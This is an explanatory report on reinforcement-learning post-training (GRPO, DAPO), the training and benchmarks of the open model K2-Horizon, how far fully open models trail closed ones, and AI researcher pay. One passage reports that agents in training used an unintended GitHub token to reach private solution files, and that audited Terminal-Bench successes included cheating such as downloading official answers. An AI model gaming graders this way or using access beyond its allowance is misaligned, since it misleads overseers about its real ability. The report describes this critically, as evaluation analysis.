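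The most common form of preference tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares a better and a worse answer to the same question and minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × (g − b))

Here g is the change in the log-probability of the better answer since this stage began, and b is the same change for the worse one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference between g and b counts. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Xu and colleagues released the pairs they used for Apertus 1.5 and the larger pool of scored answers they built them from.

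Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only tasks and a way to check the results. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. The most widely copied method is DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and the training program compares each answer's reward with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

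Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An older method, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a second model, typically as large as the first. GRPO uses the mean reward of the sampled answers instead, which saves a lot of memory and compute.

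### What DeepSeek gave and withheld

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) was the first open paper to report that reinforcement learning alone could teach a language model to reason at length. DeepSeek applied GRPO to its V3 base model without any worked examples. This training produced R1-Zero and raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the full R1 model DeepSeek added two rounds of fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning, and R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

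DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1-Zero and R1 gives the GRPO formula, as well as R1-Zero's prompt template and its two reward rules, one for correct answers and one for putting the reasoning between set markers. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade R1-Zero's answers because the model might learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. It released the weights of both models and of six smaller ones trained on R1's output, but not the training code or the training problems. The report also omits the values of two important settings, the clipping range and the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. By contrast, Ai2's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives a penalty weight of 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 16 answers per question for its 32B model.

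Without code, readers can also misunderstand which model a training stage starts from. DeepSeek reports that it used the model from the first round of reinforcement learning to generate new examples, then went back to the base model and fine-tuned that. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes this stage as fine-tuning the reinforcement-learned model, so a team that followed it would start from the wrong checkpoint.

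Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to publicly rebuild the code and data missing from DeepSeek's R1 release. It mainly produced datasets of reasoning written by R1, which others could use to fine-tune smaller models. This reproduced DeepSeek's distillation results more than its large reinforcement learning run.

### How DAPO closed the gap

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a more direct test. DeepSeek had also applied its method to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, and reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024. The DAPO team started from the same base model with plain GRPO and reached only 30. They then added five changes, one after another.

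| Change | Problem it addresses | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound but unfinished reasoning counts as wrong | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.20 to 0.28 | Answers to a question become nearly identical | 38 |
| Penalize answers gradually as they approach the limit | Answers grow too long | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | Long, rambling answers escape correction | 42 |
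| Replace questions with only right or only wrong answers | These questions teach nothing | 50 |

Clipping limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. With a limit of 0.20, a token at 1% can rise to about 1.2% before the clip stops reinforcing it. The clip doesn't limit how far a token at 90% can rise, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. The model therefore put more probability on tokens that were already likely and rarely sampled others. Raising the limit gives unlikely tokens a little more room to rise.

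The length penalty rises linearly from zero at 16,384 tokens to one point at 20,480. GRPO gives every answer equal weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a hundredth of the influence of a token in a 100-token answer. The change in token weights corrects this.

The team also prepared its 17,000 problems so that a simple program could grade them. For example, if a problem's answer was 11 − 2√6, a language model rewrote the question to state that the answer has the form k − m√n and to ask for k + m + n, which is 19. Checking a whole number is much more reliable than comparing algebraic expressions.

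The final score exceeded DeepSeek's after half as many training steps. The table doesn't show how much each change contributes by itself, because each score also depends on the changes before it. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the largest gain, which came from the last change, amounts to between two and three questions. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each question, which reduces random variation from testing but not between training runs.

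ByteDance's researchers suspect that DeepSeek left critical details out of its report. A different set of training problems could also explain part of the initial 17-point gap. The ByteDance team, which was experienced, found a recipe that worked as well only about two months after DeepSeek's report. Each change fits in a sentence or a line of code, so the missing knowledge could be written down and was either secret or unrecorded. The study is weaker evidence about novices, since ByteDance already had engineers who worked on reinforcement learning.

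DAPO also needed further work on other models. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on a model for businesses, describes instability when its developers applied DAPO to large mixture-of-experts models. They had to limit unusually large changes in token probabilities, and they cut the time per training step by 53% by choosing questions more efficiently. The K2 Team adopted DAPO's treatment of unfinished answers and of questions from which the model learns nothing, but kept GRPO's equal weight for every answer so that one long session could not dominate an update.

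For anyone who only wanted a good 32B model, fine-tuning on R1's output was easier than reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek did this with the same Qwen model, the model scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, far above what either team got from reinforcement learning.

### Olmo 3: a record of each stage

The fully open projects now publish much more than DeepSeek did. Liu and colleagues released Instella-MoE's checkpoints from the fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning stages, with the settings and data mixtures for each. They also explain that during preference tuning they switched off the mechanisms that balance work between experts, to keep the router from drifting.

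Ai2 released every stage of Olmo 3 and its reinforcement learning software, OlmoRL. It also trained a separate 7B model, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. This lets researchers study how the pre-training text affects the results of reinforcement learning. They can't do that with the DAPO experiment, because the training data for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is private and may already include many similar solutions.

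After the first release, Ai2 resumed the reinforcement learning run of its 32B reasoning model for 21 days on 224 GPUs, repeating the same set of problems. The model's score rose by more than 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, so the original run had evidently stopped too early. The extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of the total for pre-training and mid-training. A group that can read the recipe may therefore still lack the compute for such a long run.

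### K2-Horizon: five specialists in one model

The K2 Team released RL360, the software it used for reinforcement learning, with the exact versions of its components and an example configuration. The model works on long tasks in sandboxes, isolated environments where it can run programs without affecting anything else. The system runs thousands of sessions at once, but at first it stalled at about 1,024 because the CPUs coordinating the sessions could not keep up with the GPUs.

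*K2-Horizon* also describes faults that a short list of settings would not reveal. For example, if a sandbox crashes, the program drops the whole group of attempts at that task, because the crash should not count as a failure by the model. Keeping the surviving attempts would give a misleading average, since long sessions crash more often.

The team merged five specialist models into its flagship, covering search, tool use, office work, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It trained them separately partly because it had not yet solved the problems of training on all five areas together, where improving one can make another worse. Training them separately also allowed different teams to work on separate clusters.

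The team then used two methods to merge the specialists. For the weights that process every token, it combined the directions in which each specialist had changed a weight matrix, while keeping the original strengths of those directions. For most of the other weights, it averaged each weight across only the specialists that had changed it. If only one of the five specialists had raised a weight by 0.010, ordinary averaging would reduce the change to 0.002, but this method keeps the full 0.010.

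| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 37.8 | none | 46.1 |

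The merged model kept most of the specialists' gains and often outperformed them, even on command-line tasks that none of them had been trained on. The K2 Team does not report a model trained on all five areas together, so these results don't show whether merging works better than joint training.

Fine-tuning after the merge mattered even more on Terminal-Bench, where it raised the score from 46.1 to 70.2. The test's software keeps one terminal session open, so a slow program can leave the screen unchanged for a while. The agent waited in 70% of such cases in the fine-tuning examples, but in none of the 446 similar cases from the last stage of mid-training. The earlier model often kept sending commands to interrupt the program. The fine-tuning examples came mostly from two stronger open-weight models, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the finished model's ability.

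### Training environments and graders

A training environment consists of a task, the software in which the model works on it, and a grader that scores the result. Mathematics problems need little software, but the search specialist used live web search, and the tool-use specialist worked on copies of real databases while another language model played the customer. Some graders were simple programs that could, for example, count how many formatting rules an answer followed. But language models also graded all five specialists on at least some tasks.

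The choice of rewards affects what the model learns. For factual questions that have an answer, the K2 Team gave 1 point for a correct reply, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for admitting ignorance. A model that is less than 25% sure of its answer therefore scores higher on average by admitting that it doesn't know. If admitting ignorance scored 0.5, that threshold would rise to 50%.

A rising reward can overstate how much a model has improved. The office-work specialist's training score rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, but about half of that gain came from avoiding penalties for badly formed commands rather than from completing more tasks. The search specialist's score rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but the team left out sessions that ran too long. If those sessions count as failures, the score rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%.

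Models also find ways to pass tasks without solving them. The K2 Team gave its sandboxes an access token for GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the token accidentally gave agents access to the team's private files, where they found solutions to their tasks. When the team audited the finished model's 500 successful attempts on Terminal-Bench, a judge model identified 24 as cheating, including four in which the agent had downloaded the official solution. Counting those 24 as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. Training would reinforce such shortcuts if the grader accepted them, so a team needs good graders as well as many tasks.

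Public collections now supply some of the tasks used in post-training. The K2 Team took reasoning problems from the Guru collection, search tasks from REDSearcher and DeepDive, and instruction-following prompts from Nvidia and Ai2. It generated other tasks with pipelines it has released, but those pipelines cannot recreate some research problems that it obtained from outside vendors. Marin's team had also found good public data scarce.

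Closed developers keep their methods private and open-weight developers rarely publish a complete recipe, so outsiders don't know how many tasks these companies use, how many of those tasks were written by experts, or how the graders work.

Outsiders also can't calculate the compute that went into a model's reinforcement learning unless the developer publishes how many answers the model generated and how long they were. *DAPO* reports that each step used 512 questions with 16 answers each, of at most 20,480 tokens. Generating a token and then training on it takes about 8N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters, so a thousand steps with its 32-billion-parameter model would need at most about 4 × 10²² FLOP, not counting discarded questions.

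### Why the gap is wider than in pre-training

Documentation of methods has improved quickly since DeepSeek's report, and a newcomer can now download several complete systems for reinforcement learning. Outsiders still lack more than they do in pre-training, mainly because of the tasks and graders. Anyone can download trillions of tokens of filtered web text, including much that large companies prepared. Public sets of tasks are far smaller, and many cover only mathematics or short instructions. A rich company could commission thousands of its own tasks, since the K2 Team trained its office-work specialist on only 5,600, but it would still need people to design them and find the flaws in their graders.

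Settings are also harder to choose for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. For pre-training, the K2 Team could calculate a learning rate from a model's size, and Marin could forecast the loss of a large run to within 1%. For reinforcement learning, the K2 Team tuned five specialists separately, and their peak learning rates differed by a factor of five, although all started from the same model. Yu and colleagues found that small changes in data or settings could change the results greatly, and that the final training reward often had little to do with accuracy on new problems. A newcomer will therefore probably need more full-size experiments, which makes experience and compute more valuable at this stage.

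A team that is catching up can avoid much of this work by distilling from stronger models. The missing tasks and graders are a more serious obstacle for a team that wants to surpass the available teacher models, or to train a model to do something that none of them does well.

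## How far fully open models trail the frontier

Test scores roughly show how far public recipes, public data and stronger teacher models have taken the developers of fully open models. People usually express the result as a lag, the time from when a closed model first reaches a certain score to when an open model does. The best fully open model of 2026 was probably seven or eight months behind when it came out. That would make it a near-frontier model, meaning one that matches the best closed model of about a year earlier on a broad set of tests. But the estimate depends heavily on which tests and closed models are compared.

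### How to measure a lag

The calculation itself is simple:

lag = release date of the open model − earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies it to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index combines several difficult tests, including science questions and command-line tasks. On version 4.1, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026. The first closed model to reach that score was GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. By June the strongest closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60, so GLM-5.2 was also nine points behind the leader.

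Estimates of how far fully open models trail the frontier can differ by more than a year depending on which closed model is used for comparison. According to Ai2's *Language models*, OLMo 2 32B was the first fully open model to outperform both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of popular academic tests. Ai2 released it in March 2025, about two years after GPT-3.5 Turbo and eight months after GPT-4o mini. The eight-month gap probably understates the lag, because GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model. Beating it doesn't mean matching the best models of mid-2024, or even older ones such as GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and was probably stronger. If GPT-4 would have scored at least as high as OLMo 2 32B on these tests, the lag was two years.

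Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models in general trail closed ones with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months and about seven points behind the best closed ones. For the first months of 2026, it put the average gap at four months and eight points. Points don't convert neatly into months because the frontier advances in jumps. For example, Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

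The lag is harder to estimate for a single model than for an average. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and scores 153.5, so the lag is at least five months. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, GPT-5 had already passed it in August 2025, and the lag would be at least eight months. At the high end, Kimi K2.6 would have matched the best closed models in the table at release. Using the range this way somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty in the lag, since the scores of different models probably tend to be too high or too low together.

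Scores from different editions of an index can't be compared. For example, in October 2025, Epoch AI said a seven-point gap was similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its 2026 table, the same two models are less than three points apart.

A broad index can also hide larger gaps in particular areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, both measured in autumn 2026.

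### From OLMo to K2-Horizon

Epoch AI's averages cover the leading open-weight models. Fully open models are further behind the frontier, but the evidence for this is less complete and comes mostly from their own developers.

Ai2's claim for OLMo 2 32B implies that no earlier fully open model, including the first OLMo models of 2024, had overtaken both of the OpenAI models. The next generation, Olmo 3, came out in November 2025. On Ai2's tests, its base models did better than other fully open ones, such as Marin and Apertus. Its 32B reasoning model narrowed the gap to Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. But it still trailed Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba had released almost seven months earlier, in April 2025. Feuer similarly estimates that Marin's Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size.

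People at Ai2 have differed in how close to the frontier they place it. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models were "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with others of similar size. Peter Clark, the institute's interim chief executive, said on Ai2's website that its projects show you can be open and "still operate at the frontier". Clark may have meant the frontier of research, but the published scores support Lambert on performance.

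IFM released the K2-Horizon models on 3 September 2026, and Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, gave the flagship 47 points the same day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). This was 30 points above its predecessor's score. If the predecessor was the 70B model described in *K2-V2*, which came out in December 2025, that model scored 17.

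GPT-5.4 had reached at least 51 on version 4.1 by 5 March. If Artificial Analysis scored K2-Horizon on the same version or a similar one, the lag was at least six months. A rough extrapolation suggests seven or eight months. The best closed score rose nine points in the three and a half months or so between GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, and at that pace a closed model would have passed K2-Horizon's 47 about six weeks before GPT-5.4. If progress was slower before March, the lag was longer.

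Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the same model only 31 points, against a median of 18 for comparable models. The model's two scores almost certainly come from different versions of the index, so comparing the 31 with GPT-5.4's 51 would make K2-Horizon look far weaker than it is.

| Released | Model | Evidence | Tested by | Lag at release |
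|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | First OLMo models | Had not beaten both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini | Ai2 | Unknown |
| November 2024 | OLMo 2 7B and 13B | Competitive with open-weight models from Meta and Mistral | Ai2 | Unknown |
| March 2025 | OLMo 2 32B | Beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini | Ai2 | Eight months to two years, depending on the comparison |
| September 2025 | Apertus 70B | Below Olmo 3 as a base model | Ai2 | Unknown |
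| November 2025 | Olmo 3 32B | Close to Qwen3 32B but below it | Ai2 | At least six months behind an open-weight model of its size |
| December 2025 | K2-V2 | 17 points, if it was the predecessor | Artificial Analysis | Unknown |
| September 2026 | K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 47 points | Artificial Analysis | Probably seven or eight months |

The lags in the last column come from different tests and comparisons, so they don't form a trend. The jump from 17 to 47 is the best evidence that fully open models are catching up, because both scores come from the same evaluator and presumably the same version of the index. But both scores are for models from one developer, which also moved from a 70B dense model to a much larger mixture-of-experts model.

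The training details came out later than the model. The model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, lists only the final checkpoint as released, with the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints to come later, although Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, described the September release as including them. The technical report that documents everything came out in November, so for a team that wants to learn how to train such a model, the lag was closer to ten months.

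### K2-Horizon's strong and weak subjects

IFM compared its flagship with four open-weight and three closed models on 18 measures. The table shows half of those measures. GLM-5.2 represents the open-weight models because it was the strongest of the four on most of these tests.

| Test | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (tool use) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
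| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 34.0 | 34.6 | 31.1 | 28.7 | 37.3 |
| MCPMark (tool use) | 67.7 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 74.0 | 65.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| GDPval-AA (office work, Elo rating) | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,569 | 1,503 | 1,584 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
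| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual accuracy) | 23.0 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 |

K2-Horizon does best at using software tools. On Toolathlon-Verified it beat all four open-weight models and came within about two points of GPT-5.6 Luna. It also led the open-weight models at answering questions about large programming projects.

The model's results in expert science are much weaker, as *K2-Horizon* acknowledges. On CritPt, all three closed models scored about twice as high or more. The gap is also large in factual knowledge, where K2-Horizon answered 23% of the questions correctly and the closed models 40% to 45%. When it didn't know an answer, it was more likely than any of the three to say so, which fits its training, which rewarded doing so.

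The gap in office work is easier to interpret as a win rate. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 143 points below another can expect to win this share of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(143/400)) ≈ 0.30

Judges would therefore prefer K2-Horizon's work to Claude Sonnet 5's about three times in ten.

*K2-Horizon* claims first or second place among the five downloadable models on most agent and coding tests, and the model does rank there on eight of the 12. But GLM-5.2 outscored it on 14 of the 17 measures on which IFM reports scores for both. GLM-5.2 was out by mid-June, so the best fully open model trailed an open-weight model at least 11 weeks older, though GLM-5.2 has twice as many parameters. Among closed models, K2-Horizon beat Luna on four of 17 measures, Terra on four of 15 and Claude Sonnet 5 on two of 15.

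None of the three was the strongest closed model of the time. IFM left out Claude Fable 5, which had led the Artificial Analysis index in June, so the table can't show how far K2-Horizon was from the frontier. It also can't be used to calculate the time lag, because it leaves out the older closed models that first reached K2-Horizon's scores.

### What can distort the scores

IFM took the other models' scores from Artificial Analysis where it could and otherwise ran the tests in its own software, or harness. Results on agent tasks depend a lot on the harness. K2-Horizon had trouble with unfamiliar formats until its developers trained it on them, and a closed model run in IFM's harness for the first time may have the same trouble. Terra also ran at a lower reasoning level than Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, so K2-Horizon's half-point lead over Terra on Toolathlon-Verified means little. For two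 of the agent tests, IFM used only the English tasks without images, so those results aren't comparable with scores on the full tests.

Cheating is another source of error, and the K2 Team found it in some of its own model's Terminal-Bench successes. But comparing the model's corrected score with its rivals' scores would be unfair, because nobody had audited those in the same way.

Developers can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. The K2 Team used test scores to guide both its pre-training mix and its last round of fine-tuning. Closed developers probably do something similar, so this distorts the measured lag only if one side does it more. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives some evidence that open developers do it more. It compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that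 the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

The post also notes that people who run private tests on Chinese open models often use an outside hosting company to protect their questions, and that a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. The testers it describes try to avoid such hosts, but bad hosting may still account for some of the extra gap. If the factor of two did apply to K2-Horizon, its lag would be around 15 months, and it would no longer count as near-frontier.

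A distilled model's scores are still valid, but they don't show what its developers could have achieved without stronger models to learn from. K2-Horizon's final fine-tuning used examples that came mostly from two stronger open-weight models. Between the merged model and the released one, its HLE score rose from 20.0 to 32.0 and its τ³-Banking score from 19.5 to 34.0, assuming the team ran the tests the same way both times. Much of the progress toward the frontier therefore came from teachers that other companies had trained. A distilled model also can't be built before its teachers, so its lag behind the frontier includes theirs. If companies stopped releasing strong open-weight models, fully open developers would have to learn to produce such examples themselves, and the lag would probably grow.

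All these lags are measured from a closed model's public release, although its developer had the model earlier. Epoch AI's table, for example, gives December 2024 as the publication date of o3 and April 2025 as the release date of the version it tested. Counting from December adds four months to the lag of any open model compared with o3, though OpenAI may have improved o3 in the meantime. Companies also have systems that outsiders can't test. The same table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score. An agreement that limits what developers may train would have to consider these internal models too, and every open model is further behind when measured against them.

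Apart from poor hosting, most of these distortions make fully open models look closer to the frontier than they are, so the estimate of seven or eight months is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Whether large fully open models will keep coming

Ai2 has released more generations of fully open models than any other group, but it is unclear whether it will train another large model. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned in early 2026. The board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether keeping pace was the best use of donated money. He also said that work on Olmo would continue and that Ai2's plans for 2026 were fully funded.

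In May, Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reported that a new cluster of Nvidia B300 chips was in operation. Iz Beltagy, the research lead of the Olmo team, said the team's plans included "scaled pretraining", new architectures and reinforcement learning. In October, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, its new software for large mixture-of-experts models, which suggests that the institute has not given up on large models.

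But the models that followed were small. The largest model in Ai2's Olmicro suite has 2.7 billion parameters. The suite was the first of four releases in one week, and Ai2 described the other three as a research agent, a web-navigation agent and a multimodal model. The research agent, which Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presents, has 4 billion parameters. Ai2 therefore still has the means to train a large successor to Olmo 3 but has not committed to one.

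Small models still help people learn. Ai2 saved 1,707 checkpoints of the Olmicro models, and a trend fitted to the four smaller ones predicted the score of the largest to within 0.3 points. Students can use these models to practice forecasting and compare recipes, but not to learn how to manage a run on thousands of chips.

The new cluster is part of a five-year, $152 million project, with $77 million from Nvidia and the rest from the US National Science Foundation. The project's budget averages about $30 million a year, somewhat more than Arcee spent on all four of its models but only 0.6% of OpenAI's estimated research and development compute spending in 2024. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, expected Ai2 to spend the money mainly on computing for larger models. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, so only part of the money would pay for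 final runs. Ai2 also receives major funding from the Fund for Science and Technology, which is connected to the family of its late founder, Paul Allen.

Public institutions pay for much of the other work. Apertus comes from two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center, CSCS. They released version 1.5 in July 2026, before the technical report, and plan regular updates over the coming years. This makes Apertus one of the more dependable projects, but it may never get close to the frontier. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, told CSCS (2026) that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

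The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) is the developer most clearly trying to compete. *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), from the United Arab Emirates' state news agency, WAM, dates the institute's founding to May 2025. It has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Reuters describes the K2-Horizon launch as part of the country's effort to become a global AI hub. A government with that aim can afford large training runs, but it could decide that its best models are too valuable to publish in full.

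Nvidia is the most important private supporter. Besides contributing to Ai2, it supplies the Nemotron data that several open projects use, and its chief executive's foundation paid for Marin's largest run. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes Nvidia as one of the largest backers of companies that release open-weight models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to continue, since developers who train their own models buy or rent its chips. But if it withdrew its support, several projects that appear independent would lose money or data at the same time.

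The reports, data and code already public would remain available, but they would fall another month behind the frontier every month. If closed models first reached K2-Horizon's level in January or February 2026, as the extrapolation suggests, K2-Horizon will stop being a near-frontier model early in 2027, and only a stronger successor could replace it.

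## What researchers' pay and poaching show about scarce skill

Researchers' pay offers another way to judge whether the public record is enough. Meta, OpenAI and Google can download everything that fully open projects publish, yet they pay some researchers more than smaller developers spend on models. In 2025, Meta reportedly gave one recruit a package worth about twelve times what Arcee spent on all four of its models. The high pay suggests that experienced people have something the record lacks, though companies may have other reasons to pay them so much.

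### Meta's recruitment in 2025

Meta formed Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) lists many of the other recruits. Shengjia Zhao, who became the lab's scientific lead, had helped create GPT-4 at OpenAI, and Trapit Bansal had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model. Ruoming Pang had run the team that built Apple's language models. Others came from Anthropic and Google's Gemini project.

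Researchers' moves between companies are well documented, but their pay is not. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered many of his staff bonuses of $100 million and even larger annual salaries, according to Daily Sabah's *Meta offered $100M bonuses to recruit OpenAI employees*. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "just being dishonest" in implying that everyone got such offers, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) adds that an Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, confirmed the offers. Meta's spokesman replied that the $100 million combined several kinds of pay and was not a signing bonus. Meta also rejected a WIRED report of packages worth up to $300 million, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

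| Recruit | Reported figure | What it covers | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff in general | $100 million | Signing bonus | Altman's claim, which Meta disputes | Daily Sabah |
| Lucas Beyer and two colleagues | $100 million | Signing bonus | Beyer called it "fake news" | Axios |
| Matt Deitke | $250 million | Four years, with up to $100 million in the first | New York Times report; Meta declined to comment on pay | Axios |
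| Ruoming Pang | Over $200 million | Whole package | Press reports, unconfirmed | Fortune |
| Unnamed executives | Up to $300 million | Four years | WIRED report, which Meta denies | *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion | At least six years | Wall Street Journal report; Meta called it "inaccurate and ridiculous" | Axios |

A total package is worth less than a signing bonus of the same size because most of it is usually stock, which can lose value. An employee who leaves early also normally forfeits any unvested part.

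Deitke's case also shows how much bargaining affects pay. Meta first offered him about $125 million, according to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). The reported deal was for twice that, and a change in his skills can't explain the doubling. His average of $62.5 million a year is about 100 to 200 times the $300,000 to $650,000 that TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* gives for senior AI roles.

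### Departures and the moves of 2026

Several of the expensive recruits didn't stay long. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, The Decoder (2025) reported. Pang left for OpenAI after seven months, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026). Jiahui Yu, another recruit from OpenAI, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving after 14 months, VietTimes reported in *Vì sao hàng loạt nhân tài công nghệ rời bỏ Google, Meta*. Tulloch eventually joined Meta, but in September an unnamed source said he was leaving too (Albergotti, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, 2026). Over one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to People in AI figures cited by 宁.

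Other companies lost leading people in 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, and John Jumper, known for the protein model AlphaFold, left Google for OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week of June, according to *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and three longtime colleagues left in August to start their own company. Meta hired five founding members of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, including Tulloch, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI and then to Meta within about two years.

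In China, nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds the company's main models, within a year. About 30 of them joined Tencent, mainly to work on training infrastructure, data and computer vision, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The article puts top annual pay at 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on hiring by Chinese AI companies, describes packages above 100 million yuan for a few people on each company's model team and 2 to 3 million yuan for ordinary researchers there.

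Ai2 lost much of its best-known staff to Microsoft. GeekWire counted at least ten former Ai2 employees at Microsoft by May 2026, including the core of the Olmo team. They include Hanna Hajishirzi, who led Olmo, and the researchers Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld. Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Deitke had also worked at Ai2, where he started the Molmo models, before co-founding a company and joining Meta.

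### The case for scarce skill

If public reports were enough to reproduce frontier training, a company with plenty of chips would hire good engineers at ordinary salaries and give them the reports to read. Meta also had its own internal documents and had already trained several generations of Llama models, yet it still paid more than ordinary salaries to hire researchers. Companies risk their own money on these decisions and know more than outside observers about what limits their models.

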